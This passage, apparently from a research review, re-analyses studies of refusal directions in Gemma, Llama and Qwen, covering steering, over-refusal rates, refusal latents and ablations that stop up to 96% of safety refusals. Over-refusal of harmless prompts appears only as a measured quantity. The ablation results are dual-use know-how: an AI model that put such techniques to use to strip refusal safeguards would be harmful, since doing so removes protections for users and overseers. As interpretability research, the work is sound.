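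Only 18 of the 55 cosines between categories in Gemma are in the range of 0.4 to 0.6 mentioned earlier, while 26 are higher and 11 are lower. A clustering algorithm divided the directions into two groups. One contains the seven safety and policy categories, and the other contains the four categories about capability or missing information. These averages come from the published cosines:

| Pair of categories | Average cosine |
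|---|---|
| Both safety or policy | 0.71 |
| Both capability or missing information | 0.64 |
| One from each group | 0.42 |

Small samples do not explain the low values. Directions from different samples of the same category had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. These averages are somewhat inflated because the samples overlap. For example, the hate speech category has only 47 usable prompts, so two samples of 32 must share at least 17. But Joad and colleagues also drew non-overlapping samples from a pool of nearly 20,000 prompts. The directions from these samples had an average cosine of 0.96 with the direction from the whole pool, which implies about 0.96² ≈ 0.92 between two independent samples. Correcting for attenuation with that reliability raises 0.42 only to 0.46.

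A more serious concern is that ten of the eleven categories took their harmless prompts from WildGuardMix. The shared sampling error can add little to the cosines, since the directions are so reliable. But each CoCoNot direction also includes whatever generally distinguishes CoCoNot's prompts from WildGuardMix's, such as length and phrasing. CoCoNot's safety direction has an average cosine of 0.64 with the four capability directions, which also come from CoCoNot, while the other six safety directions average 0.38 with them. Differences between benchmarks may therefore account for part of the gap between safety and capability directions. They don't explain all of it, because CoCoNot's safety direction is even closer to the four safety directions from SORRY-Bench, with an average cosine of 0.85.

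### Similar rates near the ceiling

Steering along any of the eleven directions made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as one shared control knob. At the highest steering strength, however, Gemma refused 98% to 100% of harmful prompts and 88% to 100% of harmless ones. Directions with quite different effects would look alike at that strength, because the model refuses nearly every prompt.

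Lower strengths are more informative. The table shows how often Gemma refused harmless prompts when steered along four of the directions.

| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified advice | 29% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Help with crimes | 22% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Humanising | 24% | 38% | 66% | 97% |
| Incomplete | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |

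The safety directions take effect at lower strengths than the humanising direction, but a single dimension could still control refusal, since the humanising direction may contain less of whatever causes it. Comparing settings with similar over-refusal rates is more informative. At six combinations of direction and strength, the over-refusal rate was 65% to 71%, and Gemma refused 95% to 100% of harmful prompts. The directions therefore seem to offer nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and over-refusing. But this is weak evidence, because Gemma already refused 89% to 97% of harmful prompts at strength 10, which left little room for the rates to differ.

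The rates without steering are also unclear. Joad and colleagues balanced the test set so that both rates should be 50% without steering. But at strength 10, over-refusal is between 20% and 29% for every direction, even though steering towards refusal shouldn't reduce it. The labels used to balance the set may have come from another model's responses, in which case Gemma's own unsteered rates could be close to those at strength 10.

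### How the wording changes

The directions affect the reasons a model gives more clearly. Joad and colleagues asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady. When steered along the humanising direction, it replied, "I am not capable of stealing money from an old lady." It answered "I can't understand what you're saying" when steered along the incomplete direction, and "It's not right to steal money from anyone" when steered along the crime direction.

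They also measured each direction's effect by steering the model along it on 25 harmful prompts that the model would have refused anyway. A language model sorted the responses into five types: inability, safety or ethics, unclear request, no reason, and not a refusal. The table gives the most common type for each capability direction and for one safety direction.

| Direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen 7B |
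|---|---|---|---|
| Humanising | Inability (100%) | Safety (48%) | Safety (64%) |
| Indeterminate | Inability (92%) | Safety (48%) | Inability (80%) |
| Unsupported | Inability (100%) | Unclear request (40%) | Inability (84%) |
| Incomplete | Unclear request (76%) | Unclear request (60%) | Not a refusal (60%) |
| Help with crimes | Safety (88%) | Safety (92%) | Safety (100%) |

All seven safety directions led mostly to safety refusals in all three models. On Gemma, all of the refusals produced by the humanising direction cited inability, compared with at most 12% of those produced by the crime direction. This difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance, even with 25 prompts. The effect is weaker on Llama, where no capability direction produced mainly claims of inability.

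These scores are the study's best evidence that the manner of refusing can change without the decision changing, since Gemma refused nearly everything in both cases but gave different reasons. A single quantity could still explain both the decision and the reason. Two directions that both produce 100% refusal may raise that quantity by different amounts, and the reason Gemma gives could depend on the amount. If so, gradually steering Gemma along the crime direction should make it claim inability first and cite ethics only at higher strengths. Scoring the responses at every strength would test this.

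Another explanation is that the directions change how the model interprets the request. The humanising prompts ask about the model's own life or feelings. Adding their direction could make a question about theft look like a question about what the model itself can do, and claiming inability would be an ordinary answer to that question. The decision to refuse and the manner of refusing would then both result from misreading the request. Researchers could check this by asking the steered model to restate the request before it answers.

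Joad and colleagues tested whether the topics of the prompts, rather than the kinds of refusal, determine how a refusal is worded. They rewrote a category's 32 prompts to keep their subjects but invite a different kind of refusal, then computed a new direction and used it to steer Gemma on 50 harmful prompts. When they rewrote safety prompts as capability requests, refusals citing inability rose from 6 without steering to 26 with it. Rewriting safety prompts in two other ways had no such effect. Rewriting capability prompts as safety requests produced 31 safety refusals, compared with 26 without steering, a difference that could easily be chance. The original humanising direction had made Gemma cite inability every time, so the rewriting clearly removed that effect, but it may not have created a new one.

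### Why the same directions rarely suppress refusals

If every direction controls refusal in the same way, ablating any of them should also stop refusals. For each model, Joad and colleagues tested this on requests it normally refuses, drawn from all eleven categories. Ablating one category's direction stopped between 0% and 14% of Gemma's refusals, while ablating a direction computed from a mixture of categories stopped 81%.

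Ablating WildGuardMix's category direction stopped only 2% of refusals on Gemma, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that ablating a safety direction nearly eliminates safety refusals. But ablating a direction built from another set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless WildGuardMix prompts, called Curated-32, stopped 96% of Gemma's safety refusals and 25% of its other refusals. The earlier finding probably concerns this direction or one much like it, because the rates for safety refusals nearly match. The rates for other refusals match less closely, since the safety direction in the earlier test stopped 55% to 66% of them, on a different set of prompts.

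| Model | Direction | Safety refusals stopped | Other refusals stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Single category (range of 11) | 0–18% | 0–5% |
| | Curated-32 | 96% | 25% |
| | Best mixture | 97% | 41% |
| Llama-3 8B | Single category (range of 11) | 6–34% | 24–52% |
| | Curated-32 | 65% | 53% |
| | Best mixture | 79% | 52% |
| Qwen 7B | Single category (range of 11) | 0–97% | 3–81% |
| | Curated-32 | 92% | 76% |
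| | Best mixture | 70% | 51% |

Two results count against Joad and colleagues' conclusion that on Gemma only directions from diverse sources work. The curated direction works even though it comes from one benchmark, and on Qwen 7B the XSTest direction alone stopped 92% of all refusals, more than any mixture did.

The quality of the prompts may matter more than their variety. The best mixture on Gemma uses short questions that the model clearly refuses to answer, which should give a cleaner contrast between refusing and answering. Even so, two sets of 64 prompts from WildGuardMix give surprisingly different results, given that directions from repeated samples of that benchmark have a cosine of 0.98. If the two directions were that similar, ablating one would remove at least 96% of whatever lies along the other. The cosine between the two directions would show whether the selection of prompts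 made them quite different or whether the researchers ablated them under different conditions.

The gap between inducing and suppressing refusal is easier to explain, because all eleven directions could induce refusal through one shared component even if each contains too little of it to suppress refusal. If a category's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction on which refusal depends, steering a bit more than three times as hard compensates. Ablation can't be strengthened in this way, and by the earlier calculation it removes only 0.3² = 9% of the refusal component.

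Results from a smaller Qwen model, with 1.8 billion parameters, give some evidence of separate components. Ablating the indeterminate direction stopped 51% of the model's capability refusals but only 15% of its safety refusals. Ablating the curated direction stopped 60% of capability refusals and 97% of safety refusals, so each direction had a larger effect on a different kind of refusal. But the two kinds of refusal came from different prompts, so the components may again be detectors that feed one decision.

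### Matching the prompts

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the differences between benchmarks by matching every prompt. They wrote 213 sets of four questions. In one set, the model should refuse to find a fictional character's phone number because it doesn't exist, and a private individual's because of privacy. The matching harmless questions ask for the phone numbers of the Library of Congress and the user's building management. Subtracting the model's representation of each harmless question from that of its partner gives one direction for knowledge-based refusals and another for safety-based refusals.

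The two directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models, three of them ordinary chat models and three that Son and colleagues had fine-tuned to refuse both kinds of question. On Gemma 2 9B the cosine was 0.71, compared with an average of 0.42 between the two groups in Joad and colleagues' data. Better matching may explain much of the increase. The figures somewhat overstate the similarity, because Son and colleagues report each model's cosine at the layer where it was highest. They also cover only fictional names, which are one of several reasons for refusing that are unrelated to safety.

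They then divided each direction into a common part, along the line halfway between the two, and a specific part perpendicular to it. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific part 0.32 to 0.39, which they take to show that the shared component dominates. But for two unit vectors with cosine c, these lengths are always

√((1 + c)/2) and √((1 − c)/2).

When the cosine between the two directions is c = 0.70, the common part of each has length 0.92 and the remaining part has length 0.39. Both lengths follow from the cosine, so the decomposition adds no further information. Even two perpendicular directions would each have a common part of length 0.71.

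Son and colleagues also trained classifiers on one kind of refusal and tested them on the other. Classifiers trained on safety refusals were right about 81% to 86% of the time on knowledge refusals, but those trained on knowledge refusals were right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals. Son and colleagues take this as a sign that safety refusals rely more on the shared component.

A difference in size along one shared axis could produce the same asymmetry. Suppose the harmless questions are at 0 on this axis, the safety refusals at 1.5 and the knowledge refusals at 4. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals puts its threshold at 2 and misses every safety refusal, so it is right half the time. One trained on safety refusals puts its threshold at 0.75 and perfectly separates the knowledge refusals from the harmless questions. Measuring how well each classifier ranks the prompts,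 without a threshold, would show whether the directions transfer unequally.

Based on these results and a layer-by-layer analysis, Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. The part specific to knowledge refusals, as found in the last layer, stays near zero through most of the network and separates the two kinds of refusal only in the final layers. The direction common to both kinds promotes words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between their two directions contrasts words such as "presently" with words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

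This plausibly explains how the model produces the wording of a refusal, but it is weaker evidence about when the reason for refusing is determined. Activation vectors typically get longer from layer to layer, so the differences between them tend to grow too. A direction taken from the last layer also naturally fits the last layers best. Son and colleagues found a similar pattern with directions from other layers, which addresses the choice of layer but not the growth in activations. The classifiers transfer unequally in early layers, so the two kinds of request already differ there in some way.

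Steering along either direction made the fine-tuned models refuse more of the harmless questions, though the effect was small for Gemma. Son and colleagues use responses to one matched pair of prompts to show how the reason given for refusing changed. The knowledge-specific part produced more talk of uncertainty, while the safety-specific part produced more talk of safety. Son and colleagues did not score this effect over the whole data set, so Joad and colleagues' counts are stronger evidence about the manner of refusing, even though their prompts were less carefully matched.

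### Refusal latents

Joad and colleagues also searched for refusal latents, meaning sparse autoencoder latents that fire more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They used autoencoders with 16,384 latents at three layers of Gemma and listed the 1,000 most strongly associated latents for each of eleven categories. The number of latents that appeared in all eleven lists was 591 at layer 9, 517 at layer 20 and 421 at layer 31. Others appeared in only one or a few lists. They describe the shared latents as a reusable core of refusal features, and the others as a long tail tied to particular styles, such as brief statements of not understanding, or domains, such as legal disclaimers.

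An expanded version of the paper reports a core of 878 to 893 latents, which conflicts with the overlaps it reports between pairs of lists. At layer 9, the lists for XSTest and CoCoNot's safety category share only 787 latents, so at most 787 can be in all eleven lists.

Even the smaller core may be partly an artefact of the cut-off. Most latents are inactive on any given token, so fewer than 1,000 may fire more often on the refused prompts. Tied latents would then fill the rest of each list, and software that breaks ties in a fixed order would put the same ones in every list. Shuffling the refused and answered labels and repeating the count would show how large a core appears by chance.

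The labels for the latents don't establish that the tail controls style. A language model labelled each latent from the prompts that activated it most, so the labels describe requests, such as "Scenic and portrait drawing". A latent that detects requests for drawings could influence which reason the model gives, but it is part of recognising the request, not wording the reply. The labels also change with the data. One latent's label described harmful public communications when the researchers used all the data, but unsupported kinds of media when they used only CoCoNot's unsupported requests.

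Interventions give better evidence for the core. For each category, Joad and colleagues built a steering direction from ten refusal latents. At the highest strength, steering made Gemma refuse 71% to 100% of harmful prompts and 65% to 100% of harmless ones, while random latents had a much weaker effect. The latents for help with crimes made Llama refuse 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of harmful ones, which is not what an ordinary refusal control would do. Yeo and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, support the core more directly, since suppressing the latents shared by all their categories stopped far more refusals than suppressing the category-specific ones. But those categories all concerned harm, so the result doesn't extend to refusals about capability.

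Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EMORSS*, used refusal latents for another purpose, to refine a refusal direction from a linear classifier. They projected the direction onto the subspace spanned by the latents most similar to it. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering along the projected direction raised the refusal of harmless requests from 17% to 33%, compared with 24% for the original direction and 18% for a random subspace. They still steered along one direction, so the improvement suggests that the projection removed irrelevant parts of the original and isn't evidence that refusal needs several dimensions.

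### A core with a tail, or correlated factors

The core-and-tail account has the same form as a general factor with specific factors. In its simplest version, the unit direction for category i is

rᵢ = gᵢk + √(1 − gᵢ²) tᵢ,

where k is the core direction, gᵢ is how much of it the category contains, and the tail directions tᵢ are perpendicular to the core and to each other. The cosine between two categories is then gᵢgⱼ, so Spearman's test for a single factor applies. For any four categories, the three ways of multiplying cosines in pairs should give the same result.

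They don't. For WildGuardMix, help with crimes, indeterminate and unsupported requests, the products are

- 0.734 × 0.795 ≈ 0.58
- 0.310 × 0.480 ≈ 0.15
- 0.297 × 0.573 ≈ 0.17

Sampling error is too small to explain the difference. One core with a separate tail for each category therefore can't fully describe the data, and at least one of the two groups must share something beyond the core. With one safety category from each of the four benchmarks, the products are 0.56, 0.47 and 0.40, so a single core comes much closer to describing the safety categories alone.

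We could fix the account by keeping the core and adding a shared component for each group, or by replacing the core with two correlated factors, one for safety and one for capability. As with the vocabulary and arithmetic items, we can't use the cosines to choose between these descriptions.

Steering could test whether safety and capability refusals share a core. Let the safety and capability directions be a = (0.87, 0.5) and b = (0.87, −0.5), with a cosine of about 0.5. If the model refuses whenever the first coordinate is high enough, and the second only determines the reason it gives, then adding 4 units along the second axis should change the reasons but not the refusal rate. Suppose instead that there is no shared core, and that the model refuses whenever its activation has a high enough component along either a or b. The same steering raises the component along a by 2 and lowers the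 component along b by 2, so the model should refuse more often on safety grounds and answer some requests that it would normally decline as impossible or incomplete.

The core account's distinctive prediction is that the refusal rate stays constant. Ablating the core would be a less informative test, because it would remove 75% of the component along both a and b, which might stop both kinds of refusal even if they came from separate mechanisms.

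### Scoring manner at matched refusal rates

To compare manner fairly, researchers would need to hold the refusal rate fixed below its ceiling. Based on interpolation from Gemma's results, the model would refuse half of the harmless prompts when steered at a strength of about 23 along the crime direction, or about 43 along the humanising direction. Researchers could then compare the reasons and wording of the refusals at those two settings. Repeating this at other refusal rates would show how manner changes with the rate along each direction. If the two patterns clearly differed, that would rule out a single quantity controlling both manner and refusal.

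Li and colleagues' scheme provides most of the scores needed here. A language model that applied it agreed closely with the human coders on reasons (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and apologies (0.93), but less closely on whether the response contained a safer alternative (0.61). Li and colleagues did not examine activations, so nobody has yet combined this scoring with the steering experiments described here.

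Partial compliance needs its own score. Joad and colleagues counted refusals with WildGuard, a classifier that agreed with human annotators on 96% of the responses on which the annotators agreed with each other. The annotators disagreed on about 11% of responses, including requests for clarification and partial help after a disclaimer. This disagreement matters most for the incomplete direction, which tends to make a model ask for more context. Miao and colleagues describe another borderline case, in which a model responds to an emotional but harmless request with reassurance instead of doing the task. Son and colleagues could miss such a response because they counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot".

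*Refusal Steering* (2025) uses a graded refusal score, which could capture partial compliance better than a yes-or-no label, and measures how well the score correlates with activations at each layer of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper also argues that refusal is not concentrated in a single direction, because the ten largest coordinates of its steering vector account for only 1.9% of the total magnitude. This doesn't rule out a single direction, since one direction can be spread over thousands of coordinates.

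It would also help to have directions for manner that don't come from different kinds of request. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which describes a method for steering models towards more constructive refusals, has models write two kinds of refusal. One gives a reason and suggests a safe alternative, while the other is one short sentence with no explanation. Subtracting the average activation for the short refusals from the average for the explained ones would give a direction for manner, with the decision to refuse held constant. *ALTSTEER* computes its refusal direction from harmful prompts alone, by subtracting the average activation for those the model answered from the average for those it refused.

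Without a control for wording, dimensions of wording can look like dimensions of refusal. Wang and colleagues extracted their directions for refusal on instruction from finished responses, which included five differently worded refusals to each question. Some of their five dimensions may therefore describe wording, which could be one reason the five did not give reliable control.
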